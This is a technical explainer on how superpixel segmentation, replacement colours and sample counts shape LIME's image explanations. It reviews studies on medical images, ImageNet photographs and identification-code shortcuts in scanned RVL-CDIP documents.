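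Implementations of LIME also have different defaults. VisuaLIME uses SLIC, while Xplique, a library of explanation methods, uses quickshift. The table compares the original code's settings with VisuaLIME's.

| Algorithm | Settings | Original LIME | VisuaLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | kernel_size, max_dist, ratio | 4, 200, 0.2 | 5, 6, 0.7 |
| SLIC | n_segments, compactness | scikit-image's defaults: 100, 10 | 250, 2 |
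| Felzenszwalb | scale, sigma, min_size | scikit-image's defaults: 1, 0.8, 20 | 250, 0.6, 45 |
| Compact watershed | markers, compactness | not built in | 250, 0.001 |

The original code accepts any function that returns a region number for each pixel, so users can still supply compact watershed. Felzenszwalb's method needs the most care. With scikit-image's default scale of 1, regions stop growing almost immediately, and a 224×224-pixel image could have as many as 2,500. LIME's usual 1,000 altered copies are too few to estimate that many weights reliably.

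### What the segmentation rules out

LIME fits one weight per superpixel, so its map can change value only at the borders produced by the segmentation algorithm. The size of a superpixel therefore limits the IoU just as the size of a Grad-CAM cell does. If a classifier relies on 300 pixels inside a superpixel of 1,490, no selection of superpixels can have an IoU above 0.20 with those pixels.

A common fault is a superpixel that contains both object and background. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) shows photographs of two skin lesions, one with varying colours and one with blurred borders, in which LIME put parts of the lesion and the surrounding healthy skin into the same superpixel. LIME would have highlighted the same region whether the classifier had relied on the lesion or on the healthy skin. Another lesion had sharp borders, and LIME separated it cleanly from the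 skin but divided it into only two superpixels, which were much larger than those elsewhere in the image. The explanation was therefore least detailed in the lesion, the area a doctor would most want to examine.

An algorithm can also split one object among many regions, and Hryniewska and colleagues give zebra stripes as an example. Suppose the stripes divide a zebra into 40 superpixels. LIME hides each superpixel with a probability of one half, so a typical altered copy hides about 20 of them. The chance that a copy shows the whole zebra is about one in a trillion, as is the chance that it hides the whole zebra. The surrogate's weights therefore mainly measure what one more stripe adds to a half-hidden zebra. If the classifier recognises the animal from any ten stripes, every weight will be close to zero, even though the zebra as a whole determines the answer. A picture of the top five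 superpixels would also show at most an eighth of the stripes.

Borders may also follow texture or lighting. If a shadow falls across a face, the algorithm may separate the lit half from the dark half, and a viewer may conclude that the classifier used only one side. *DSEG-LIME* (2024) points out that superpixel algorithms were not designed to tell objects apart, and replaces them with a foundation model for segmentation.

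Image noise can move the borders too. Hryniewska and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to ten images of handwritten digits and measured how much the explanations changed. With strong noise, the maps changed less when a person had fixed the digit's outline in advance. Both versions used k-means, the clustering method behind SLIC, for the automatic part, so the experiment doesn't measure how sensitive quickshift is to noise.

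### Neat borders

The outline of a highlighted patch comes from the colours of the image alone, even when it fits a dog's ear so exactly that the classifier seems to have picked out the ear.

LIME would produce equally neat pictures if it received random numbers instead of class scores. About half of the superpixels would get a positive weight by chance, and LIME's display function would highlight the five with the largest weights, because by default it accepts any weight above zero. If the image has 60 superpixels and the dog covers 20 of them, five superpixels chosen at random would include at least one piece of the dog 88% of the time, and that piece could have a perfect outline.

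If thin lines mark the borders of all the superpixels, including those LIME didn't highlight, a viewer can tell that the ear was already a separate region and that LIME only selected it.

### Comparing the algorithms with areas marked by hand

Schallner and colleagues ran an early test of how much the superpixel algorithm changes LIME's explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in images of single blood cells, with a test accuracy of 96.4%. They chose 100 images of infected cells that each had one visible sign of the parasite and marked the relevant area by hand. The network classified 85 of these cells as infected. For those 85, the researchers used the Jaccard coefficient (IoU) to compare the marked area with LIME's most important superpixel.

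| Algorithm | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's settings | 0.523 | 0.215 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.856 | 0.183 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 | 0.055 |
| SLIC, tuned | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Compact watershed, tuned | 0.979 | 0.006 |

Tuning raised quickshift's score by 0.365, while switching from tuned quickshift to the best algorithm added only 0.090, so most of default quickshift's disadvantage came from its settings. Schallner and colleagues tuned each algorithm to maximise this same score, so the results probably overstate how well the settings would work on new images.

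The top scores are also surprisingly high for a comparison between a superpixel and a hand-drawn mark, possibly because the calculation counted background pixels outside both areas as matches. In 2019, the Python library scikit-learn still offered a Jaccard function that did this for yes-or-no labels. If the parasite and the superpixel each covered 2% of the image without touching, such a function would return 0.96, although the true IoU would be 0. It would favour algorithms that make small regions, wherever they lie. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened, so the differences between the top algorithms deserve little weight.

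Even a correct IoU would measure localisation rather than faithfulness. Schallner and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold elsewhere. They expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features, where Felzenszwalb's method might do best.

### Segmentation compared with the choice of method

Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested faithfulness instead, in a larger study titled *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based*. They split several methods that hide image regions into steps and recombined the steps in more than 300 ways. They tested each combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the networks AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

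The images were divided into either a plain 7×7 grid or SLIC superpixels from 49 centres, so the regions had about the same average size in both cases. The edges of the hidden regions were softened, so the replacement colour was strongest in the middle of a region and faded towards its border. The same soft masks could then blend the weights of neighbouring regions into a separate value for each pixel.

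Pihlgren and Främling scored each map by subtracting its deletion score from its insertion score, so a higher score is better. The table gives the mean scores in percentage points for four ways of calculating the weights, all with the same type of smoothing.

| Regions | Values | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | One per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid | Blended per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
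| SLIC | One per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC | Blended per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

PDA uses the average drop in the class probability when a region is hidden, and RISE uses the average probability when it is visible. SHAP fits a linear model like LIME's but weights the altered copies differently. Within each row, the best and worst of these four calculations differ by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. For LIME, replacing the grid with SLIC added 2.4 points, and blending added 1.8 with the grid and 0.8 with SLIC.

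The gain from SLIC is decent evidence that, for everyday photographs, regions that follow colour are better than squares of the same average size. The gain from blending is harder to interpret because blending adds no information about the classifier. It computes pixel values from the same 49 or so weights, much as upsampling does for Grad-CAM. Without blending, all pixels in a region tie, and the test has to hide them in an arbitrary order. Part of the improvement may come from replacing that order with one that starts near the middle of the region.

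The number of altered copies mattered more than any of this. With randomly chosen regions hidden, LIME scored 6.8 points with 50 copies, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000. This makes sense because a linear model with 49 regions has 50 numbers to estimate, including its constant. Fifty copies are barely enough to determine them, while 400 provide extra data to average out errors. A finer segmentation adds more numbers to estimate, so it needs more copies.

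Pihlgren and Främling didn't test quickshift, LIME's default, so their results don't show how it would compare. They also caution that a map with a high score may not be more useful to people, and they doubt that such scores can fairly compare different types of map.

### Regions drawn by hand

If no algorithm separates the object from its surroundings, a person can draw the border using LIMEcraft, a tool built by Hryniewska and colleagues. The user outlines an area or loads a prepared mask, such as a radiologist's outline of a lesion. LIMEcraft then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no superpixel crosses the outline. The user also chooses how many superpixels each part gets, and can therefore examine a lesion in fine detail. LIMEcraft then fits a linear model, as LIME does.

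LIMEcraft also lets the user change the selected area and run the classifier again. In one example, a classifier gave a skin lesion a 54.8% probability of being a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole. Changing the lesion's colour switched the prediction to a benign keratosis-like lesion, with 99.8% probability. Digitally removing the hairs lowered the probability of a nevus to 33.5% and made melanoma the most likely class. The classifier was only 64.6% accurate, so a doctor wouldn't have relied on it, but the example shows that hair can affect a diagnosis even when the user is mainly interested in the lesion.

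Twenty people compared LIMEcraft with LIME on five everyday photographs and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. Some of the largest differences were in border placement and control over the number of superpixels. Participants who knew LIME well gave its automatic borders lower ratings. But the study asked for opinions and didn't measure whether people found more faults in the classifier. Participants also disagreed about whether they would use LIMEcraft in future.

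The main objection to hand-drawn regions is that they build the expert's expectations into the explanation. Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge that someone who doesn't notice a lesion won't mark it. A ruler or hospital label that nobody suspects will also go unmarked. If the user leaves the background in a few large pieces, LIME can't separate such a shortcut from the skin around it. The finished picture can also mislead, because a highlighted lesion with a perfect outline looks as if the outline came from the classifier, when a doctor drew it.

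This is a good reason to keep the background finely divided, and to draw regions around possible shortcuts as well as the expected evidence. A hand-drawn region is then a fair test of whether a particular object mattered. It is much less suitable for finding what else the classifier might have used, so it helps to run LIME with automatic regions too.

### Checking the regions before running LIME

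Segmentation takes seconds and doesn't require the classifier, so it is worth checking the superpixel borders. scikit-image's `mark_boundaries` function draws them over the image. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation* recommends trying several algorithms on a representative set of images and then adjusting the settings. It is best to choose the algorithm and settings before seeing any LIME results, to avoid favoring the segmentation that gives the most pleasing explanation.

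The suspected evidence should have a region of its own. To check this, one can measure what share of the evidence lies in the region and what share of the region is evidence. Suppose a copyright mark of 60×12 pixels, printed over grass, lies entirely inside a superpixel of 1,490 pixels. The first share is 100%, but the second is 48%, so if LIME highlights this superpixel, the classifier may have used the mark or the grass around it. Reducing kernel_size or drawing a box around the mark would separate the mark from the grass. If the evidence is spread over many superpixels, merging them into one region lets LIME hide all of it at once.

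Running LIME again with a different segmentation shows which parts of the result depend on the superpixel borders. If LIME highlights the dog's head both times but the outline changes, the general location is better supported than the outline. The caption should list the segmentation algorithm, its settings, the random seed, the image size and the number of regions so that others can repeat the analysis.

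## Computing and reading LIME's weight for a whole region

Once the segmentation is fixed, LIME computes one weight for each region, which is roughly how much higher the class score is on average when the region is visible than when its replacement covers it. A region can get a low weight even though the classifier relies on something inside it. Other pixels in the region may lower the score, the evidence may continue into the next region, or the replacement may look too much like the original.

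### From random copies to a coloured picture

Let d be the number of regions. For each altered copy, LIME draws a list z of d zeros and ones, as if tossing a coin for every region. A one keeps the region and a zero hides it. Garreau and Mardaoui write the value of pixel u in region j of the copy as

x(u) = zⱼ ξ(u) + (1 − zⱼ) r(u)

where ξ is the original image and r the replacement, by default the region's mean colour. LIME records the class score y that the classifier gives to each copy.

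Each copy has a proximity weight, which sets how much it counts in the fit. For a copy that hides s of the d regions, it is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. The original image has a proximity weight of 1, a copy with half its regions hidden has 0.50, and a copy with everything hidden has 0.0003. In practice the proximity weights differ much less than this, because coin tosses rarely stray far from half. With 60 regions, about 97% of copies hide between 22 and 38 of them, which gives proximity weights between 0.72 and 0.29.

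LIME then finds the intercept β₀ and the region weights β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The first part is the surrogate's squared error over all the copies. The second part, called a ridge penalty, pulls the weights towards zero. With the default λ of 1 and 1,000 copies, it shrinks them by only about 1%, so Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

LIME's usual picture of the top five regions doesn't show the size of their weights. Chaves's *A comparison of methods for generation of perturbed samples for LIME* reports a weight of 0.075 for the top region and 0.024 for the fifth in a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "lion" with a probability of 0.36. The top region's weight is about three times the fifth's, but the usual picture highlights both the same way. A heatmap of the weights would show the difference.

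### What the weight measures

The exact solution of this fit is complicated, but Garreau and Mardaoui show that it becomes simple when the bandwidth is so large that all copies count equally:

βⱼ = 2 × (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f])

Here f is the class score, E[f] is its average over all possible copies, and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is its average over the copies in which region j is visible. Half of the copies show the region, so E[f] lies midway between the average with the region and the average without it. The formula is therefore the same as

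βⱼ = E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f | zⱼ = 0]

If the classifier's average score is 0.30 with the region and 0.22 without it, the weight is 0.08. The default bandwidth isn't large, but the formula is still a good approximation for an ordinary number of regions. With 60 regions, for example, the proximity weights lower the average share of hidden regions only from 50% to about 49%.

As in the zebra example, both averages come from half-hidden images, so the weight doesn't show what hiding only this region in the original photograph would do.

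LIME colours a whole region even if only 100 of its 1,500 pixels mattered, because all 1,500 share the same zⱼ and so appear and disappear together. The region's weight is about 0.08 whether 100 pixels add 0.0008 each or all 1,500 add about 0.00005 each. More copies would make the estimate of 0.08 more precise, but would not show where in the region it came from.

### Evidence and counter-evidence in one region

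Suppose that the classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed coefficient a(u) and adds up the results. Showing region j instead of its replacement changes each of its pixels from r(u) to ξ(u), which adds a(u) × (ξ(u) − r(u)) to the score. The other regions contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel out of the difference. The weight is therefore the sum of these changes over the region:

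βⱼ = Σ a(u) × (ξ(u) − r(u)), for all pixels u in region j

For a linear classifier, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that this result holds at any bandwidth.

Because the weight is a sum, strong evidence against a class can cancel strong evidence for it in the same region. Suppose that a small mark adds 10 to the class score and its surroundings subtract 8. If both lie in one region, its weight is +2. A plain region that adds 3 then ranks above it, although the mark is the strongest evidence for the class in the image. With five such plain regions, the usual picture would leave out the mark. If the surroundings subtracted 12, the region's weight would be −2, and it would not appear in a picture of positive regions.

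Separating the mark from its surroundings would give two regions with weights of +10 and −8, and the mark would rank first. With a fixed replacement colour, the total stays at +2 however the region is divided. With mean-colour replacement, the weights can also change because each new region has its own mean.

Because real image classifiers aren't linear, Garreau and Mardaoui examined how far the result carries over by comparing LIME with integrated gradients, one of the pixel-level methods in the chest X-ray comparisons. This method averages each pixel's gradient as the image changes gradually from the fully replaced version to the original, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Summing these values over a region gives the linear formula, with the average gradient in place of the fixed coefficient.

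They measured the overlap (IoU) between the two methods' top five regions. On 32×32-pixel images, the overlap fell from 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer to 0.71 for the deepest of four networks. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 expected for two unrelated lists. Adding up pixel contributions therefore explains part of what LIME does with modern networks, but far from all of it. Cancellation is a real risk in these networks, but integrated gradients can't show exactly how much cancelled.

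### A shape split between regions

Many objects are recognisable only if enough of them is visible. Garreau and Mardaoui model this with the artificial classifier described earlier, which returns 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright. Suppose the shape extends over p regions and LIME hides regions by turning them black. The classifier then returns 1 only if all p regions are visible, which happens in one copy out of 2ᵖ.

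If one of the p regions is already visible, only p − 1 coin tosses still have to succeed, so the average score is 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. If that region is hidden, the score is always 0. By the large-bandwidth formula, the region's weight is the difference:

βⱼ = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹

A region that contains no part of the shape does not affect either average, so its weight is 0. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate can explain. For this detector, R² is p/(2ᵖ − 1).

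| Regions sharing the shape | Weight of each | Sum of the weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 27% |

The importance is divided evenly between the regions, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe, but with three or more regions the total also shrinks. The detector still depends completely on the shape, but a straight-line fit captures less of that dependence as the number of regions grows. Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formula on a handwritten digit, using LIME's default bandwidth and 1,000 copies, and five repeated runs gave weights close to the predicted ones.

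The size of each piece does not affect the result. If 99 pixels of a 100-pixel shape lie in one region and the last pixel lies in the next, both regions get a weight of 0.5. A segmentation border that misses the edge of an object by one pixel can therefore halve the object's weight and colour a neighbouring region that is almost all background. A detector for a real object would probably tolerate one missing pixel, so the effect should be weaker in practice. The effect matters most when a classifier needs several separate parts at once, such as all the characters of a printed code.

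Splitting a shape across regions can also change how the regions rank. If a shape covers four regions, each has a weight of 0.125. A patch of background that raises the score by 0.2 on its own would rank above all four, although the whole shape can raise the score by 1.

LIME produces the same weights for the opposite kind of classifier, which needs only one of several regions. The table compares the two kinds for an image with two relevant regions.

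| | Score if both are needed | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both regions visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first visible | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second visible | 0 | 1 |
| Neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of each region | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intercept | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The two LIME pictures would be identical, even though hiding either region destroys the prediction in the first case and hiding just one has no effect in the second. The intercepts differ, but the pictures don't show them. The quickest way to tell which case applies is to run the classifier with each region hidden separately, then with both hidden.

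### When a hidden region is still recognisable

The weight compares a region with its replacement, so it measures only the effect of what the replacement removes. If every pixel in a region already has the region's mean colour, as is nearly true of plain snow, the weight is zero for any classifier, apart from sampling noise.

Under the linear formula, a region's weight can be zero even when the classifier uses that region. Suppose the classifier uses the region's overall brightness, with the same coefficient for every pixel. The pixels' differences from their mean add up to zero, so the weight is zero even if the region has a lot of texture. Mean-colour replacement removes detail but keeps the average colour, so LIME can't detect evidence that consists only of that average.

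A fixed replacement colour has the same problem with regions that already have that colour. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, a linear classifier had large coefficients in an entirely black corner of the image. LIME gave that corner a weight of zero when the replacement colour was black.

Chaves looked for photographs in which default LIME fails for this reason. One shows a black tarantula on a pale background, and the segmentation puts the whole spider in a single region. Filling the region with its mean colour left a black, spider-shaped patch, and "tarantula" was still among InceptionV3's five most likely classes. When Chaves filled the region with the mean colour of its neighbours, all the spider classes dropped out of the top five. The network had clearly used the spider, but default LIME didn't highlight it.

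Chaves found 12 such photographs by looking through 5,500 ImageNet images for likely cases and by running LIME on 300 images that mean-colour replacement changed very little. Chaves then tried other colours, such as the average of the neighbouring regions or the median colour along the image border. Depending on the method, these gave better results on 9 to 11 of the 12 photographs. Chaves had chosen the photographs because the default failed on them, so the comparison favours the alternatives and doesn't show which colour is best for ordinary images.

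The hardest case was a photograph of a sticking plaster. The plaster filled one region, so the region kept the plaster's outline whatever colour Chaves gave it. The more closely a segmentation follows an object, the more of the object's shape remains when the region is recoloured.

LIME may give too low a weight to anything still recognisable after every region of the image has been replaced, so it is worth looking at that version of the image before running LIME.

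### Filling the gap with generated content

Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hidden area with content that fits its surroundings. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested this with LILI, a version of LIME that uses the inpainting network LaMa. It compared LILI with default LIME and with LIME-G, a 2020 method that uses an older inpainting network. On the photograph of the plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, which none of the eight fixed-colour rules did.

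Inpainting can also restore the object it was meant to remove. In a photograph of three rose hips, a thin rim of red pixels stayed visible around the hidden area, and LaMa redrew the fruit from it. LILI therefore extends each hidden area by a few pixels. When it extended the area by eight pixels, LaMa filled the area with background and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

The researchers first measured how realistic the altered copies were using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's internal features for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. They measured explanation quality on 100 ImageNet photographs by cropping each one to a rectangle around the highlighted regions and running the classifier on the crop. This score is lower, and better, when the rectangle is small and the class probability stays high. For stability, they ran each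 method ten times per photograph with the same segmentation and measured how well the rankings of the top ten regions agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | FID | Best mean crop score | Agreement between runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 | 8.7–9.2 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.1–12.6 |

LILI's copies are much more realistic by this measure, but realism alone doesn't make a good replacement. If LaMa had redrawn the rose hips, the copy would look very realistic but wouldn't test the effect of removing them. Using a generative model doesn't guarantee realism, since LIME-G's copies scored worse than plain mean colours.

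The gain in explanation quality is modest. LILI's advantage over LIME, 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, is equivalent to keeping the same class probability in a rectangle about 17% smaller. The middle half of LILI's scores spans more than 1.0, and the best result was chosen from four extensions tested on the same 100 photographs. All four beat LIME on average, with mean scores from −1.692 to −1.816. The test uses only a rectangle around the regions, so it provides little evidence about their outlines.

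LILI's rankings were slightly less stable than LIME's. Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, LIME always fills a given region with the same colour, while LaMa's filling depends on which other regions are hidden. Second, extending the hidden areas makes them overlap, so hiding one region also removes part of its neighbours. A LILI weight therefore reflects more than the pixels coloured in the picture. If a small piece of evidence lies near a border, the eight extra pixels could lead LILI to attribute it to the wrong region.

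### Why smaller regions need more copies

Smaller regions would reduce cancellation and separate marks from their backgrounds, but they make the weights harder to estimate. If the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of σ and LIME uses n copies, the standard error of each weight is roughly 2σ/√n. With 1,000 copies and σ = 0.2, the standard error is about 0.013.

If someone cuts every region into four and the evidence is spread evenly, each piece has about a quarter of the old weight, but the standard error stays about the same. LIME therefore needs about 16 times as many copies to estimate the smaller weights with the same relative precision. The problem is worse when the classifier recognizes a shape only when all of it is visible. If the shape covers ten regions, only one random copy in 1,024 shows all of it, so a default run would contain about one such copy.

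Chaves's lion photograph shows this kind of noise on a small scale. The standard LIME software and Chaves's own version, which follows the same procedure, gave the same first six regions in the same order, with weights that differed by 0.002 to 0.007. The seventh region was a different piece of the background in each run, with a weight of 0.015 in one and 0.019 in the other.

Smaller regions also reduce the variety of the copies. With 50 regions, about 100 of 1,000 random copies show at least 60% of the regions. With 200 regions, only about three do, because the share of visible regions stays closer to one half. If the classifier can't recognise the object in a half-hidden image, nearly all the scores are close to zero, and the linear fit has very little variation from which to estimate the weights.

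Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* with a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with 99.46% probability. With 50 regions and 1,000 copies, LIME clearly singled out some regions. As the number of regions rose to 200, the weights became very small and nearly equal.

To fix this, they vary how much each copy hides. For each copy, they draw a number q between 0 and 1 and show each region with probability q, so nearly complete and nearly empty images become as common as half-hidden ones. To avoid changing what LIME estimates, they multiply each copy's proximity weight by a correction that undoes the oversampling. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the scores covered a wider range and the weights differed more. On the hyena, the method highlighted the same spot at every number of regions tested.

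The correction gives the additional, nearly complete copies almost no influence on the fit, so with unlimited copies the method would give the same weights as ordinary LIME. With 200 regions, the corrected sample is only as informative as about 125 equally weighted copies, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. Some of the greater variation between the weights could therefore be noise. The consistent spot on the hyena suggests that not all of the variation is noise, since those maps were averages of ten runs. Leaving out the correction would let the nearly complete copies influence the fit substantially, but it would also change what the weights mean.

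Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights settle down as the number of copies grows. For a class score between 0 and 1, their theorem guarantees that all the weights together are within a distance ε of their limit, with probability at least 1 − η, if n is at least a constant times

d⁷ × e^(4/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

This number of copies is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary. With 60 regions, the default bandwidth, an ε of 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, the full version of the bound gives more than 10⁴⁹ copies. The paper's experiments matched the theory with 1,000. The theorem shows that the noise disappears as n grows, but it doesn't help in choosing n. In particular, the factor d⁷ doesn't necessarily mean that doubling the number of regions requires 128 times as many copies.

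A more practical method is to increase n until repeated runs agree. Finer regions usually need more copies. On scanned documents, Telnoff and colleagues found that the rank correlation between runs fell from 0.975 with a 4×4 grid to 0.615 with their finest division.

### Rankings that change from run to run

Researchers disagree about how unstable LIME is, partly because they use different versions of it. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show two runs on one image whose results overlapped by less than 0.4, although each run used 16,384 copies. They attribute this instability to tiny proximity weights. In their formula, this weight depends on the number of hidden regions, so a copy that hides 10 of 20 regions has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit and pushes the region weights towards zero.

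In the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse, the same copy has a proximity weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues' diagnosis therefore applies only to software that counts hidden regions in this way. Printing the proximity weights of a few copies shows whether the diagnosis applies. If nearly all of them are close to zero, increasing the bandwidth will probably help more than adding copies.

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, CVPR 2024) addresses two kinds of instability in LIME. A region's rank can change between runs, and its weight can switch between positive and negative. In one example, a photograph of an Egyptian cat, LIME marked some regions as evidence for the class in one run and against it in another.

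To find regions whose weights have an uncertain sign, SLICE draws many random samples from the altered copies, fits the linear model to each sample, and estimates how often each region's weight is positive. If the sign isn't consistent, SLICE stops hiding that region and leaves it out of the explanation. It repeats this until only regions with a stable sign remain. SLICE also blurs hidden regions instead of blacking them out. For each image-network pair, it uses the blur strength at which a linear model fits the scores best.

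Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two collections, with InceptionV3 and ResNet-50, running each method 20 times. They combined the stability of the signs and of the ranks into one measure, and SLICE scored significantly higher than LIME in all four combinations of network and collection. Most of the improvement came from the blur, which alone scored almost as well as the full method.

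They also tested faithfulness by hiding regions in order of importance and averaging the drop in the class probability. A negative average means the probability moved in the wrong direction. They estimated the chance of this at 32% to 41% for LIME, depending on the network and collection, and at 0% for SLICE. When they restored regions instead, the chance was 32% to 57% for LIME and 0% to 5% for SLICE. On the standard deletion and insertion tests, SLICE's advantage was significant but small, with median differences of 0.002 to 0.010 in the area under the curve. SLICE took 89 seconds per image with InceptionV3, compared with 19 for LIME, and 45 seconds with ResNet-50, compared with 12 for LIME.

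These comparisons probably favour SLICE. The faithfulness tests that averaged the change in probability used SLICE's own blur to hide regions, but LIME had learned its weights from copies with regions hidden in black instead of the default mean colour. Lindl and colleagues used the default and found an agreement of 0.889 between runs for the top ten regions, so ordinary LIME may be more stable than the SLICE results suggest, at least for its most important regions.

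The blur also changes what the explanation measures. It reaches only two pixels in each direction, so it removes fine texture but leaves colours and shapes almost intact, and a black spider would still look like a black spider. SLICE's map may therefore be repeatable but unfaithful, because it measures the effect of fine detail and can miss evidence in larger shapes, as mean-colour replacement can.

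*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, cites SLICE. In their 2026 studies, Lindl and colleagues changed the replacement, and Telnoff and colleagues changed the regions. Neither study compared its results with SLICE, so it isn't known how SLICE would perform against better replacements or regions.

Users can measure the noise in their own results without any of these variants by keeping the segmentation fixed, running LIME five or ten times with different random copies of the image, and reporting the average and spread of each region's weight. Regions that swap ranks between runs are effectively tied, so the picture should include both or neither. Fixing the random seed produces the same picture every time, but it hides the noise without reducing it.

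## When superpixels hide a shortcut: identification codes in scanned documents

In scanned documents, a printed code that covers a tiny part of the page can affect the predicted class. Telnoff and colleagues tested whether LIME finds such codes in RVL-CDIP, the standard dataset for training and testing document classifiers. The dataset contains 400,000 greyscale page images in 16 categories of about equal size, including letters, invoices and résumés. The pages come from an archive made public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies, and the parties to those lawsuits stamped identification codes on nearly all of them to keep track of them. The code has nothing to do with what makes a page an invoice or a letter, so a classifier that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

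### Codes that predict the category

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined 11,200 of the pages and found at least one code on 92% of them. The position and digits of the codes differ between categories. On handwritten pages, almost all codes lie in a narrow strip at the right edge of the lower half, and about 99.9% start with the digit 5. This may be because companies kept documents of the same kind in the same files, which then received consecutive numbers.

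To measure how well the codes predict a page's category, Larson and Leach trained a classifier only on features such as a code's position, size and digits, and the categories of the pages with the nearest numbers. It classified 69.2% of test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. CLIP, a general image model not trained on RVL-CDIP, reached only 43.7% using the whole page. An earlier study by Larson and colleagues, summarised in ACM's *DocEng '25* (2025), had reached roughly 40% from the codes alone.

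These results show that a classifier could use the codes, but not that ordinary classifiers do. In *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024) looked for such reliance in ten document classifiers. They found that codes of particular styles kept appearing in the same parts of the page, which would let a classifier predict the category from the code alone. They also searched for small changes to a page that would switch the prediction. On RVL-CDIP, 25–50% of predictions depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features. Telnoff and colleagues cite this figure as the share of predictions affected by the codes, but it covers all such features, so the share for codes alone may be smaller.

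### Nine ways to divide a page

Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the full RVL-CDIP training set of 320,000 pages. They then ran LIME on test pages from invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that look alike and that the network often confused. LIME hid regions by painting them black and used between 100 and 8,000 altered copies of each page.

They compared nine segmentations. Two came from the colour-based algorithms quickshift and SLIC. The third made a region of each rectangle that text-recognition software drew around the text it found. The fourth was a plain 4×4 grid that ignored the text. The other five kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid, from 1×1 (the whole background as one region) to 30×10.

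The researchers measured stability as the rank correlation between the weights from repeated runs on the same page. They also reported the surrogate's R² and the deletion and insertion scores, computed by hiding or restoring whole regions. Higher values are better for every metric except deletion.

| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
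| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 1×1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

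Text boxes alone had the best insertion and deletion scores, and only the plain 4×4 grid was more stable. Quickshift was the least stable and had the worst insertion score. As its regions were restored, the average probability of the correct class was 0.080, barely above the chance level of 0.0625 for 16 classes.

Yet quickshift had the second-best deletion score. A few black patches on white paper may be enough to disrupt the network's prediction, in which case the probability would fall early whichever regions LIME ranked first. Hiding the regions in random order would show how much of the score this explains, but Telnoff and colleagues don't report such a test.

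The insertion scores probably favour the text boxes too. When the boxes are the only regions, the background seems to stay visible throughout, judging by the drop in score from 0.764 to 0.179 when it was added as a region. If so, the insertion test for text boxes starts from white paper with black bars over the text, while the test for superpixels starts from an all-black image. The network is much more likely to recognise a form from the paper and bars than from the black image.

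### Why a finer grid isn't always better

Each cell of the 4×4 grid covers 6.25% of the page, and each cell of the 30×10 grid covers 0.33%. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with ever finer grids, agreement between runs fell at every step, from 0.875 to 0.615. With grids of 10×10 or finer, the combination was less stable than SLIC.

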